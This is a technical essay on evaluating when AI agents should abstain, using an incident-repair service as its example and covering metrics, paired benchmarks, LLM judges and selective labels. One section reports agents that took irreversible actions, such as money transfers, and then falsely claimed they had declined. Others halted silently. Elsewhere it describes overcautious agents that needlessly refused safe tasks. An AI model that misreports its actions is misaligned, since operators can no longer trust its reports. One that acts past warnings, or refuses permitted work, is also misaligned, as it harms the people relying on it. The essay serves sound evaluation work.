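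The intervals for recall, based on the 100 should-decline cases, are 71.1% to 86.7% for System A and 82.6% to 94.5% for System B. These overlap, so System B's advantage in recall is less certain than its disadvantage in precision. Because both systems handled the same incidents, the company could compare recall more reliably by counting the should-decline cases that only one of them declined.

All these intervals assume the incidents are independent, which is often false in computer operations. One failing disk can raise four alerts in an hour, and the service may decline all four for the same reason. If System A's 120 abstentions came from 30 faults with four alerts each, the company effectively has 20 right decisions out of 30, and the interval widens to 49% to 81%.

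Wilcox and colleagues had a similar problem, because each model answered every question six times. They used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data and measures how much the result varies between them. They drew 10,000 samples of whole questions, keeping all six answers to each question together. The company could likewise sample whole faults, keeping all the alerts from each fault together.

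Intervals of this kind don't account for disagreement about the labels. Suppose reviewers dispute 12 of System A's 120 abstentions. The company had counted six of them as right and six as needless. Precision is 61.7% if all 12 are counted as needless and 71.7% if all are counted as right. The company can report that range next to the Wilson interval.

### Risk–coverage curves

So far, each system has had one fixed setting. Moving a confidence threshold changes both the coverage and the error rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, calculates both for a threshold *τ*:

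- coverage = cases with confidence of at least *τ* ÷ all cases
- selective risk = wrong answers among those cases ÷ number of those cases

Selective risk is 100% minus accuracy on acted cases. Plotting it against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. System A has 88.0% coverage and System B has 70.0%, both with a risk of 7.0%. If the company lowered System B's threshold until the system also acted on 88.0% of incidents, its risk would normally rise above 7.0%. That would suggest System B has worse judgement and not just a more cautious setting.

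A complete curve also contains the system-relative abstention precision at every threshold. Let *R*(*c*) be the risk at coverage *c*, so that *R*(1) is the risk when the system acts on everything:

- abstention precision = (*R*(1) − *c* × *R*(*c*)) ÷ (1 − *c*)

For System A this is (14.4% − 6.2%) ÷ 12%, or 68.3% as before. This method has the same drawback as rejection quality, because measuring *R*(1) requires acting on every incident. Case-based precision can't be calculated from the curve, which shows only whether actions were wrong, not whether a safe action existed.

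Some systems have no curve to plot across rejection rates. Condessa and colleagues note that a classifier with a built-in reject option may need retraining for each new rejection rate. Likewise, a language model that decides in words whether to call an engineer may have no threshold to adjust, so its results can be plotted only as a single point.

### The area under the curve

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under the curve as a popular measure. A lower area is better. To calculate it for a finite set of cases, an evaluator sorts them from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the first one, first two, first three and so on up to the full set, and averages those error rates.

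Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. For example, across ten incidents, System C makes one error, on the incident it was most confident about. System D makes four errors, on the incidents that rank fourth, eighth, ninth and tenth in its confidence.

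| Incidents acted on | System C's risk | System D's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 to 7 | 25% falling to 14% | 25% falling to 14% |
| 8 | 13% | 25% |
| 9 | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Area (average of all ten) | 0.293 | 0.174 |

System D has the better area even though it makes four times as many errors. Its advantage comes entirely from settings where it would hand at least seven of the ten incidents to an engineer, and few companies would pay for a repair service that handled so few. When the systems handle eight or more incidents themselves, System C is clearly safer.

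Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve is the average risk that a case ends in an undetected failure. It is 0.10 for System C and 0.13 for System D, which reverses their order. When Traub and colleagues compared confidence scores, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of six data sets.

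Even a better area averages over thresholds the company will never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on classifiers' uncertainty, warns that a policy can have a good area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet be the worse choice at 80%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* therefore also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes a model to a series of target error rates and measures how far the error rate on test data falls from each target. This measure suits a company that has promised customers a limit on failed repairs.

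The area also reflects both accuracy and ranking, so a system that makes fewer errors overall has a lower area even if it ranks its cases no better. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* subtracts the area of an ideal ranking, in which the system declines every error before any correct answer. Traub and colleagues cite evidence that the difference still depends on overall accuracy.

The range of coverage used in the calculation can change the result without anyone noticing. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), an attempt to reproduce an earlier result, found that the original paper hadn't stated the coverage range it used to calculate the area under its curve. Some of the original figures suggested that the range stopped at 73.7%. An ideal ranking would then have scored about 0.01, but the original paper gave 0.068. The reproduction had to calculate everything over both the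 shorter range and the full curve. On one combination of model and data, the original finding held only over the shorter range.

Tied confidence scores can also make the result depend on the order of the data. Suppose a service labels its confidence only "high", "medium" or "low", and two of its ten "high" incidents went wrong. At a coverage of five incidents, a program that lists the successes first finds no errors, whereas a random choice of five would contain one on average. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) had this problem with a score that took only three values, and used the average over random choices to remove the effect of file order.

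### Measures that share a name

Two papers can use the same name for different calculations. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* defines "precision" as the share of the model's answers that are correct, which is accuracy on acted cases. By that definition, Systems A and B both have a precision of 93.0%.

"Abstention recall" also has two formulas. The simpler one divides correct abstentions by all the cases where the model should abstain, which gives System A 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%. Most readers would expect this formula from Wen and colleagues' description of recall as the share of cases where the model abstains when it should. But Wilcox and colleagues, following Wen and colleagues, also count wrong answers to answerable questions against the model. This adds System A's 42 wrong actions on should-act cases to the denominator and lowers its recall to 80 ÷ (80 + 20 + 42), or 56.3%.

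Combined with case-based precision, this formula treats those 42 incidents inconsistently. The service lowered its recall by acting on them and failing, but declining them would have counted as needless abstention and lowered its precision. Only a correct repair avoids both penalties. That may be reasonable in a score for overall reliability, but it makes recall a poor measure of how well the service recognises incidents with no safe action.

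"Abstention rate" usually means the share of all cases that the system declined. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) calculates it only over questions that require abstention, which makes it a measure of recall. The paper defines the over-abstention rate in the usual way, and Wen and colleagues list that measure as the "over-conservativeness score".

The term "abstention accuracy" has the least settled meaning. Wen and colleagues use it for the share of all cases that a system either answers correctly or is right to decline. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* uses almost the same formula with system-relative labels. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Meet, Compare, or Abstain*, report an "abstain accuracy" of 0.971 and a "leak rate" of 0.029 on a test set with 35 unanswerable questions. Those figures match 34 correct abstentions and one failure to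 abstain, so their measure appears to be recall.

| Name | Where | What it measures | System A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* | Correct actions ÷ all actions | 93.0% |
| Abstention precision | Wen and colleagues; Wilcox and colleagues | Right abstentions ÷ all abstentions | 66.7% |
| Abstention recall | Kirichenko and colleagues | Right abstentions ÷ should-decline cases | 80.0% |
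| Abstention recall | Wen and colleagues; Wilcox and colleagues | As above, with wrong actions on should-act cases added to the denominator | 56.3% |
| Abstention rate | Wen and colleagues | All abstentions ÷ all cases | 12.0% |
| Abstention rate | Itai and colleagues | Right abstentions ÷ should-decline cases | 80.0% |
| Abstention accuracy | Wen and colleagues | Correct actions and right abstentions ÷ all cases | 89.8% |
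| Abstain accuracy | *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* | The same, with system-relative labels | 90.0% |
| Abstain accuracy | Ren and colleagues | Apparently right abstentions ÷ should-decline cases | 80.0% |

A supplier could describe System A's "abstention accuracy" as 80% or 90% and cite a published definition for either figure. A company comparing suppliers should ask for the five counts and the labelling standard, and calculate the measures itself.

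## Testing abstention before deployment

Before the company lets the incident service restart real systems, it should test how well the service abstains. The test set should include some incidents labeled should-act and others labeled should-decline. The company runs the service on these incidents in a simulated environment, checks both the service's actions and its statements, and reports needless and missed abstentions separately.

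### Building pairs of cases

The most informative test cases come in pairs that differ in one detail. The company can copy the record of a night when a restart would have fixed the slow database, then add a few dozen read errors to the disk's log in the copy. The service should restart the database in the original and decline in the copy. If it reliably does both, it must be responding to the disk errors, since they are the only difference.

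If the should-act and should-decline cases aren't paired, a service can score well for the wrong reason. For example, if the should-act cases come from last year's tickets and engineers wrote the should-decline cases for the test, the written ones may well be shorter and tidier. A service could then appear cautious by declining every short ticket, without ever checking a disk.

Liu and colleagues built *AGENTABSTAIN* from 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should act on and one it should decline. The two versions differ in the instruction, the data or the tools. In one pair, the agent has to find a boarding-pass email and save the attached ticket. The should-act version gives the booking code, while the should-decline version omits it and several emails in the inbox fit the request.

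Their main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent both acts in the should-act version and declines in the should-decline version. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that ignores the case and acts at random with probability *p* gets the first version right with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

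The pairs cover eight scenarios. For each one, the table gives an invented equivalent for the incident service, along with the average paired accuracy of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Scenario | Equivalent for the incident service | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | One monitor reports a healthy disk and another reports read errors | 28% |
| Conflicting constraints | "Restart the database without dropping any connections" | 33% |
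| High-stakes action | The ticket asks for a restart of every database in the region | 36% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up the orders database" | 39% |
| Missing detail | "Restart the replica", when there are three | 51% |
| Risk discovered on the way | The logs reveal that a backup is running | 55% |
| Tool failure | The disk check returns an error every time | 56% |
| Insufficient tools | The service has no tool that can check the disk | 67% |

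The models detected missing or broken tools more reliably than contradictions. In the conflicting-constraints scenario, they passed about 90% of the should-act tasks but only 41% of the should-decline tasks. This is a concern for incident work, where two monitors often give conflicting readings. A company should test many cases with contradictions and report each scenario separately, because a good average could hide a service's inability to handle them.

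Real incident queues also contain faults that no longer exist. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 coding tasks based on bug reports that other programmers had already resolved. People had verified that none of the tasks required a code change. The researchers used five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step). They concluded that the models have an "action bias", a tendency to act even when they should not.

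Telling the agents to reproduce the bug before patching it helped somewhat, but they then wrongly declined to patch bugs that were only partly fixed. For the slow database, this suggests testing three versions of an incident: the database is still slow, it has recovered, or it has recovered for some applications but not others. A service that stops after checking one application will get the third version wrong.

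Someone should check the pairs, since a faulty one lowers a good service's score. Liu and colleagues generated theirs automatically and ran the steps of each should-act task to confirm that it could be completed. Three of the researchers then judged 100 pairs. Each rated between 94 and 98 of them as well designed, but all three agreed on only 89. Three outsiders later judged another 40 and were unanimous on 39. In a company, engineers who didn't write the pairs could check them.

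The number of pairs limits what a test can detect. With 263 pairs, the 95% intervals for paired accuracy extended about 5.5 points in either direction. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many pairs. A company with 50 pairs can spot a service that often decides cases it should decline, but it can't tell whether a new version is three points better than the old one.

### Running the service

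The tests need a sandbox, a simulated environment where a restart can't harm anything. Liu and colleagues used 42 sandboxes, each with 3 to 29 tools. The same tool call in the same state always gave the same result.

A sandbox also lets the company test the repairs the service declined to make, which would be reckless on a live system. After the service declines an incident, the company can restore the starting state, make the service carry out the repair it would have chosen, and see whether the repair works. This shows how many of the declined cases the service would have got wrong, which is the measurement the system-relative standard requires.

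In these 42 environments, only the agent changes anything. In a real incident, an engineer may restart the database while the service is still reading the logs. Some test cases should therefore change partway through, so that an action safe at the start becomes unsafe.

The company should run every case several times. Liu and colleagues ran the whole set three times with two models. GPT-5.5 got inconsistent results on 16.2% of the should-decline tasks and 9.6% of the should-act tasks. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 37.3% and 23.2%, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The overall scores were much more stable, with paired accuracy varying by about three points or less. A single run is enough for a rough overall score but is weak evidence that the service will handle a particular kind of incident correctly.

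The company also has to test the whole service, because results for a model don't carry over from one harness to another. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to a different harness, it passed 92.2% of the should-decline tasks instead of 79.0%, but only 69.5% of the should-act tasks instead of 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 mostly gained on the should-act side, where it rose from 64.2% to 81.3%. (The change for Claude Opus 4.7 also involved a different provider serving the model, so the harness may not explain all of it.)

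Liu and colleagues excluded 83 runs that ended without a decision, 77 of which had reached the limit of 30 turns. Counting the excluded runs as failures barely changed the ranking, though it lowered GPT-4o's paired accuracy from 33.3% to 30.5%. A company has good reason to count them as failures, because the system has neither fixed the slow database nor called the engineer.

### Checking what the service did and said

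Liu and colleagues used a program to search each run's log for actions the agent should not have taken, and a language model to judge from the agent's final message whether it had declined. Both checks had to agree in tasks that involved changing something, but only the language model's judgment counted in tasks that just asked for a report, because there the agent should have withheld the answer itself.

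The two checks give four outcomes on should-decline tasks. These are their shares across all the models:

| | The message declines | The message does not decline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent withheld the action | Abstention: 59.9% | Silent halt: 17.8% |
| The agent took the action | Abstention claimed after acting: 2.6% | No abstention: 19.7% |

In the rarest and most dangerous outcome, the agent does something it can't undo, notices the problem, and then reports that it has declined. The cancelled flight was one example. In others, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but transferred 500 dollars anyway. Both models acted and then claimed to have abstained in roughly one in ten of the should-decline tasks that involved a change.

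If the incident service restarted a database and then wrote "I have not proceeded because the disk may be failing", a judge that read only the message would record a correct abstention. Abstention precision and recall would both rise, even though the restart took the database down. An engineer who believed the message might also look elsewhere for the cause of the outage. Checking the log exposed 98 of the 115 cases that Liu and colleagues found. The other 17 were requests for reports, where only the judge's verdict counted.

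The log has to include failed attempts, because a check of the final account balance would miss them. In one should-decline task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Silent halts affect the scores more because they are so common. Kimi K2.5 halted silently in 37.6% of the runs where it should have declined. Liu and colleagues count these halts as failures, and counting them as abstentions would raise the model's paired accuracy from 33.5% to 57.6%. A company could report silent halts separately to see whether its service needs better judgement or only needs to tell someone when it stops.

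Testers can also use the logs to find out why a system failed to abstain. In the scenarios where the warning appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning. For the incident service, such a failure would mean restarting the database after reading the disk errors, and more monitoring data would do little to fix that.

Clarifying questions need a further check, because a service can ask many useless ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test from Scale AI, gives agents tasks with obstacles, such as missing or contradictory information, that they discover only as they work. Its main score, Ask-F1, combines the precision of the agent's questions with its recall of the obstacles. Suppose a task has five obstacles, and an agent asks ten questions, four of which each uncover a different obstacle. The agent's precision is 40%, its recall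 is 80%, and its Ask-F1 is 53%. Asking about everything would raise recall but lower precision.

This precision counts questions, while abstention precision counts cases. If the incident service asks the engineer six questions about one database and only the last is useful, it has abstained correctly once, but five of its questions have wasted the engineer's time. It makes sense to report both measures.

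### When the judge is wrong

People can't read thousands of responses for every version of a service, so a language model usually judges them. Its mistakes can badly distort abstention precision. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Suppose a judge correctly labels 88% of abstentions and 88% of other responses, and a system abstains in 100 of 1,000 cases. The judge flags 88 of the abstentions, but it also wrongly flags 12% of the other 900 responses, or 108. Only 45% of the 196 flagged responses are real abstentions.

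The next table applies the same calculation to System A, which made 80 right and 40 needless abstentions.

| Judge's accuracy | Flagged should-decline cases | Flagged should-act cases | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 40 | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 98% | 79 | 56 | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| 95% | 77 | 81 | 48.7% | 77.0% |
| 88% | 73 | 138 | 34.5% | 72.8% |

With the least accurate judge, recall drops by seven points but precision falls by almost half. System A acted on 860 should-act cases, so even if the judge mislabels only a small share of them as abstentions, those errors outnumber the 40 needless abstentions the system actually made.

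The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. GPT-5.4, the judge Liu and colleagues used, disagreed with the majority of three human labellers on only 4 of 200 responses, but in all four it labelled the response an abstention and the majority did not. About 136 of the 200 responses were not abstentions, so it was wrong on roughly 3% of those. On System A's incidents, that error rate alone would reduce the measured precision from 66.7% to about 55%.

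For a service that repairs databases, the log removes most of this problem. If the log records a restart, the service did not abstain, however the judge classifies its message. The judge is needed only when the service took no action, to distinguish proper handovers from silent halts.

Tests that consist only of questions have no such log, but an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the counts. Let *n* be the number of responses, *t* the share of abstentions the judge recognises, and *s* the share of other responses it recognises. Then:

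- actual abstentions = (flagged − (1 − *s*) × *n*) ÷ (*t* + *s* − 1)

For the 196 flagged responses, this gives (196 − 120) ÷ 0.76 = 100. To correct precision, the evaluator applies the formula separately to should-decline and should-act cases. For System A, this recovers the 80 right and 40 needless abstentions. But the correction is sensitive to the error rates. If the evaluator thought the judge was right 90% of the time instead of 88%, the corrected precision would be 56% instead of 67%. The sample that people label should therefore be large and include many ordinary actions as well as abstentions.

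Changing the judge can also change which system looks better. Liu and colleagues had two other models rejudge the responses of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 led in paired accuracy by 58.8% to 55.1% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led by 64.2% to 61.2% when GLM-5 was. The majority verdict of all three judges matched the human majority on 94.6% of responses, compared with 97.1% for GPT-5.4 alone.

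The judge's prompt included a label showing whether the agent was supposed to act or abstain, with a warning that the label might be wrong. This could bias the judge, much as knowing the system's choice could bias a human labeller. Liu and colleagues checked 200 items and found that a hint about the task's category changed only about 1.5% of verdicts, so the effect was probably small.

### From unanswerable questions to agents

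*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old. Abstention precision was generally high, but recall was weak and uneven, ranging from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference to recall, which was similar for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

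The best-known result concerns reasoning models, which receive extra training to work through a problem before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They were worse even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

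Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards confident answers. That is plausible, and they found a similar decline in another family of models after training that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But the 24% figure comes from two models, both modest by 2026 standards, so it's weak evidence about current models.

Liu and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None reached a paired accuracy of 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the should-act tasks but only 59.1% of the should-decline tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the should-decline tasks.

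Newer models were not consistently better at abstaining. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the pass rate on should-act tasks rose from 74.6% to 87.4%, while the rate on should-decline tasks fell from 69.8% to 61.1%. DeepSeek's models changed in the same direction. In the Claude and Gemini families, the later models were better at abstaining, by 13 and 22 points respectively. However, the later models in those comparisons were also larger, as with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results don't show whether newer training was responsible.

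For automated remediation, the most worrying result may be that the models were no better at declining when a task involved changing something. They passed 58.5% of the should-decline tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for a report. A company can't assume that a model that answers questions it should decline will decline more reliably when it can run a restart command.

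### Estimating precision from published results

Liu and colleagues don't report abstention precision, but their figures allow a rough lower limit. Suppose an agent declined every should-act task that it failed. Because there are equal numbers of should-act and should-decline tasks:

- minimum precision = should-decline pass rate ÷ (should-decline pass rate + should-act failure rate)

For Claude Opus 4.7, this is 79.0 ÷ (79.0 + 23.5), or 77%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is 65.4 ÷ (65.4 + 9.5), or 87%.

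The true figure should be higher, because some of the failed should-act tasks were not refusals. An agent could also fail by skipping a required step or halting silently. The calculation assumes that the judge made no mistakes and treats the published rates, which are averages over the eight scenarios, as simple shares of all tasks.

A closer estimate is possible, because Liu and colleagues also analyse the judge's verdicts with signal detection theory. Their analysis gives each model two numbers. The first, *d′*, measures how well the model separates should-decline from should-act tasks. The second, *c*, measures how reluctant it is to abstain. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the two rates behind these numbers are:

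- share of should-decline tasks the model declined = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)
- share of should-act tasks the model declined = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

For Claude Opus 4.7, *d′* is 1.73 and *c* is 0.01, which gives a hit rate of 80.4% and a false-alarm rate of 19.1%. Its abstention precision is 80.4 ÷ (80.4 + 19.1), or 81%. This estimate uses only the final messages, so it includes a few cases in which an agent acted and then claimed to have abstained.

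The last column below converts the estimate to the incident service's mix, where one case in ten is a should-decline case.

| Model | Should-act tasks passed | Should-decline tasks passed | Minimum precision | Estimated precision | Estimate at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 87% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 77% | 81% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 83% | 88% | 46% |
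| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 84% | 89% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 71% | 76% | 26% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same paired accuracy, but they would serve an on-call engineer very differently. At the service's mix of incidents, about two in three of Claude Opus 4.7's calls to the engineer would be needless, compared with roughly two in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though Claude Opus 4.7 would miss fewer failing disks. Whether a model passed one version of a pair was almost unrelated to whether it passed the other, so paired accuracy was close to the product of the two pass rates (60% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The two models can therefore have similar scores despite their different errors, because the product doesn't show which pass rate is low.

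Gemini 3 Flash has the second-highest estimated precision on the test's even mix, although it failed more than half of the should-decline tasks. It rarely declined, but it was usually right when it did.

These figures mainly show how much a single score can obscure. They don't establish how the models would perform in the incident service, because the tasks involved emails, flights and documents more often than databases.

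### Instructions and checkpoints

A company whose service does badly in these tests could instruct the service to be more careful or add software that checks each action before it happens. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested both approaches with seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel, database and server administration. The agent should have paused in the 120 hazardous scenarios. The other 24 were safe because the user had supplied whatever was missing.

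In the first approach, the prompt told the agent when to pause. In the second, a checkpoint intercepted every tool call and checked for three reasons to pause: a missing input, an unconfirmed state or a missing approval. A separate model judged the approval without seeing the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder to trick both the agent and that model at once.

The table gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused, followed by the share of safe scenarios in which it carried out the task.

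| Model | No measures | Instructions | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

With the instructions, GPT-4o paused more often on tasks that called for it, but it carried out only one of the 24 safe tasks because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The same instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to carry out safe tasks. A company therefore can't predict how a cautious prompt will affect its service without testing the prompt on cases where the system should act.

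Abstention precision would have hidden GPT-4o's problem. The model paused in 100 hazardous scenarios and failed to complete 23 safe ones. If all 23 were needless abstentions, its precision was 100/123, or 81%, which sounds respectable. An agent that declined everything would have scored 83%, because there were five hazardous scenarios for every safe one.

The checkpoint did best on hazardous scenarios for all seven models, and it restored most of the lost usefulness. Llama 3.1 8B, however, already tended to act, so the checkpoint could only hinder it, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 91.7% to 75.0%.

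These results are encouraging, but there are too few safe scenarios to establish how much a checkpoint interferes with safe tasks. Completing 22 of 24 gives a 95% Wilson interval from 74% to 98%. The real uncertainty is larger, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 24 original scenarios and had a model paraphrase each five times. If the safe scenarios followed the same pattern, they came from only four originals.

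Some of the hazardous scenarios also did not test abstention in the sense used here. In 54 of the 120, the agent lacked approval, so declining was closer to a policy refusal. In another, the user asked for a server restart, and the agent was supposed to restart the server and confirm that it was running before reporting success. An agent that reported success without checking made an unsupported claim, but it was right to restart the server.

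It is also unclear what the checkpoint's remaining failures were. No model paused in more than 91% of the hazardous scenarios. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the rest to agents that declined on their own, without calling a tool, so the checkpoint had nothing to block. If that is right, those agents did no harm, and their results belong with the abstentions or the silent halts. A company that runs this kind of test should record whether the agent attempted the action, so that it can distinguish a harmless refusal from a damaged database.

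## Estimating abstention precision in live use

In a sandbox, the company can restore the start of an incident and make the service carry out the repair it declined, but it can't do that with a live system. When the service leaves a slow database alone and calls an engineer, the engineer works on it and nobody finds out what a restart would have done, so the company knows how many incidents the service declined but not how many it was right to decline.

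The success rate of the repairs a service made is a good estimate of how often its declined repairs would have worked only if the service declines at random. System A instead declines the incidents that look risky. Its actions succeeded 93.0% of the time, and applying that rate to its 120 abstentions would suggest that about 112 were needless. That would put its abstention precision at about 7%, when the actual figure is 66.7%.

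### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The paper's main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, and judges do not release defendants at random.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work on small loans. A model stricter than the loan officers was easy to check, because repayment records existed for the borrowers it would have refused. But there were no such records for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have accepted. A cautious incident service creates the same gap, because it leaves no record of how the repairs it declined would have turned out.

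Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data. Their "counterfactual score" is the average score a system would get if it couldn't abstain. It is meant for buyers who may need the predictions hidden by abstentions, such as a hospital whose radiologist would also be unsure about a scan. Accurate hidden predictions raise this score but lower abstention precision, because they suggest the system was needlessly cautious. In one of the paper's examples, two classifiers decline the same inputs, but one would have got 80% of them right and the other 60%. The first has the higher counterfactual score, but its system-relative abstention precision is only 20%, compared with 40% for the second.

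Choe and colleagues need two conditions to estimate the hidden scores. One is that the scores are "missing at random", which means that among incidents with the same recorded evidence, the declined ones would have turned out no differently from the others. This holds if the service decides from the recorded evidence alone and never saw the incidents in training. It can fail if the service also read an engineer's chat message that the record leaves out.

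"Positivity" means that the service had at least a small chance of acting on every incident. If it always declines when the disk log contains a read error, its other restarts can't show how a restart would go on such a disk. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, 2024) consider random abstention impractical for systems that hand cases to people. When a system uses a fixed threshold, they compare cases just on either side of it. If repairs succeed 90% of the time when the service only just decided to act, about 90% of the repairs it only just declined would probably have succeeded too. The comparison doesn't show how repairs far beyond the threshold would go, and few incidents lie close to it. On real data sets, many of the effects that Palomba and colleagues estimated at the threshold were statistically indistinguishable from zero, possibly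 because the test sets were small.

A company can also create the missing randomness by running some of the declined repairs, chosen at random. Before doing that, it can get part of the answer from three safer methods.

### Replaying recorded incidents

In replay, the company runs the service on records of past incidents and sees which ones it declines, with no risk to live systems. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, worked with hundreds of its own teams to collect and label real incidents for testing its incident agent. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes the system behind such tests (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping computer services running). Each test case combines the root cause, which the agent never sees, with a snapshot of the signals available at the time. Rerunning live investigations had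 failed because the systems kept changing and the data expired.

The early snapshots contained little beyond the signals tied to the fault, so the agent looked better than it was. After the team added related components and background noise, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The team also lost 35% of its test cases because it could no longer recover expired data. A narrow snapshot of an abstention might leave out the conflicting reading that made it right to decline, so the company should save a broad record as soon as the service declines.

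The answer key also needs care, because Datadog's agent helps write the root causes in it. People review those with low confidence scores, and Barton reports studies that compared the results with human judgements, but an agent could still make the same mistake in the key as in its answers. To measure abstention precision, it would be safer to have engineers check a sample of the root causes without relying on the agent.

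Replay shows what the service would decide, but not what a declined restart would have done, because that restart didn't happen on the night of the recording. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (2026), a paper on financial agents, allows two policies to be scored on the same recorded events only if the payoff of each candidate action is observable and the actions don't materially affect the outcomes. A small trade in a large market might come close to meeting these conditions, but a restart doesn't, because it drops connections, clears memory and changes every later measurement.

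### Comparing drafts with the engineer's repair

The service can also record the repair it would have made. After the incident, the company compares that repair with what the engineer did.

Some teams already work in a similar way. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* describes an agent that investigates about 250 incidents a month for the team behind Kiro, a coding tool. The agent has read-only access to live systems by default and posts its diagnosis for an engineer to act on. Increasingly, it drafts fixes too, which a person must review. The software company Elastic compared an AI's verdicts on security alerts with the reasons analysts gave for closing them, and agreement rose from 60% to 92% after a redesign. Agreement is a useful check on a verdict, but it doesn't reveal the consequences of a repair.

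For the incident service, the value of the comparison depends on what the engineer did:

| The engineer's repair | What the company learns |
|---|---|
| The drafted repair, which worked | The abstention was probably needless |
| The drafted repair, which failed | The service was right to withhold that repair |
| Another repair available to the service, which worked | A safe action existed, but the draft's result is unknown |
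| Something the service can't do, such as replacing a disk | The draft's result is unknown |

Even the top row leaves some doubt, because the engineer may have checked something first that the service couldn't check.

The resolved cases are also a biased sample, since engineers mostly make the drafted repair when it looks safe. Suppose they made it in 40 of System A's 120 declined incidents and it worked in 32. Applying that 80% success rate to all 120 would give 96 needless abstentions, although the true number is 40. Comparing engineers can reduce this bias a little. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others, and a company could likewise study the shifts of the engineers who restart most readily, though even they leave some restarts untried.

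An engineer who reads the draft first may follow it, which would inflate agreement. The company could hide a random share of the drafts until the engineer has chosen a repair, and measure agreement only on those. Hiding every draft would deprive engineers of useful help in the middle of the night.

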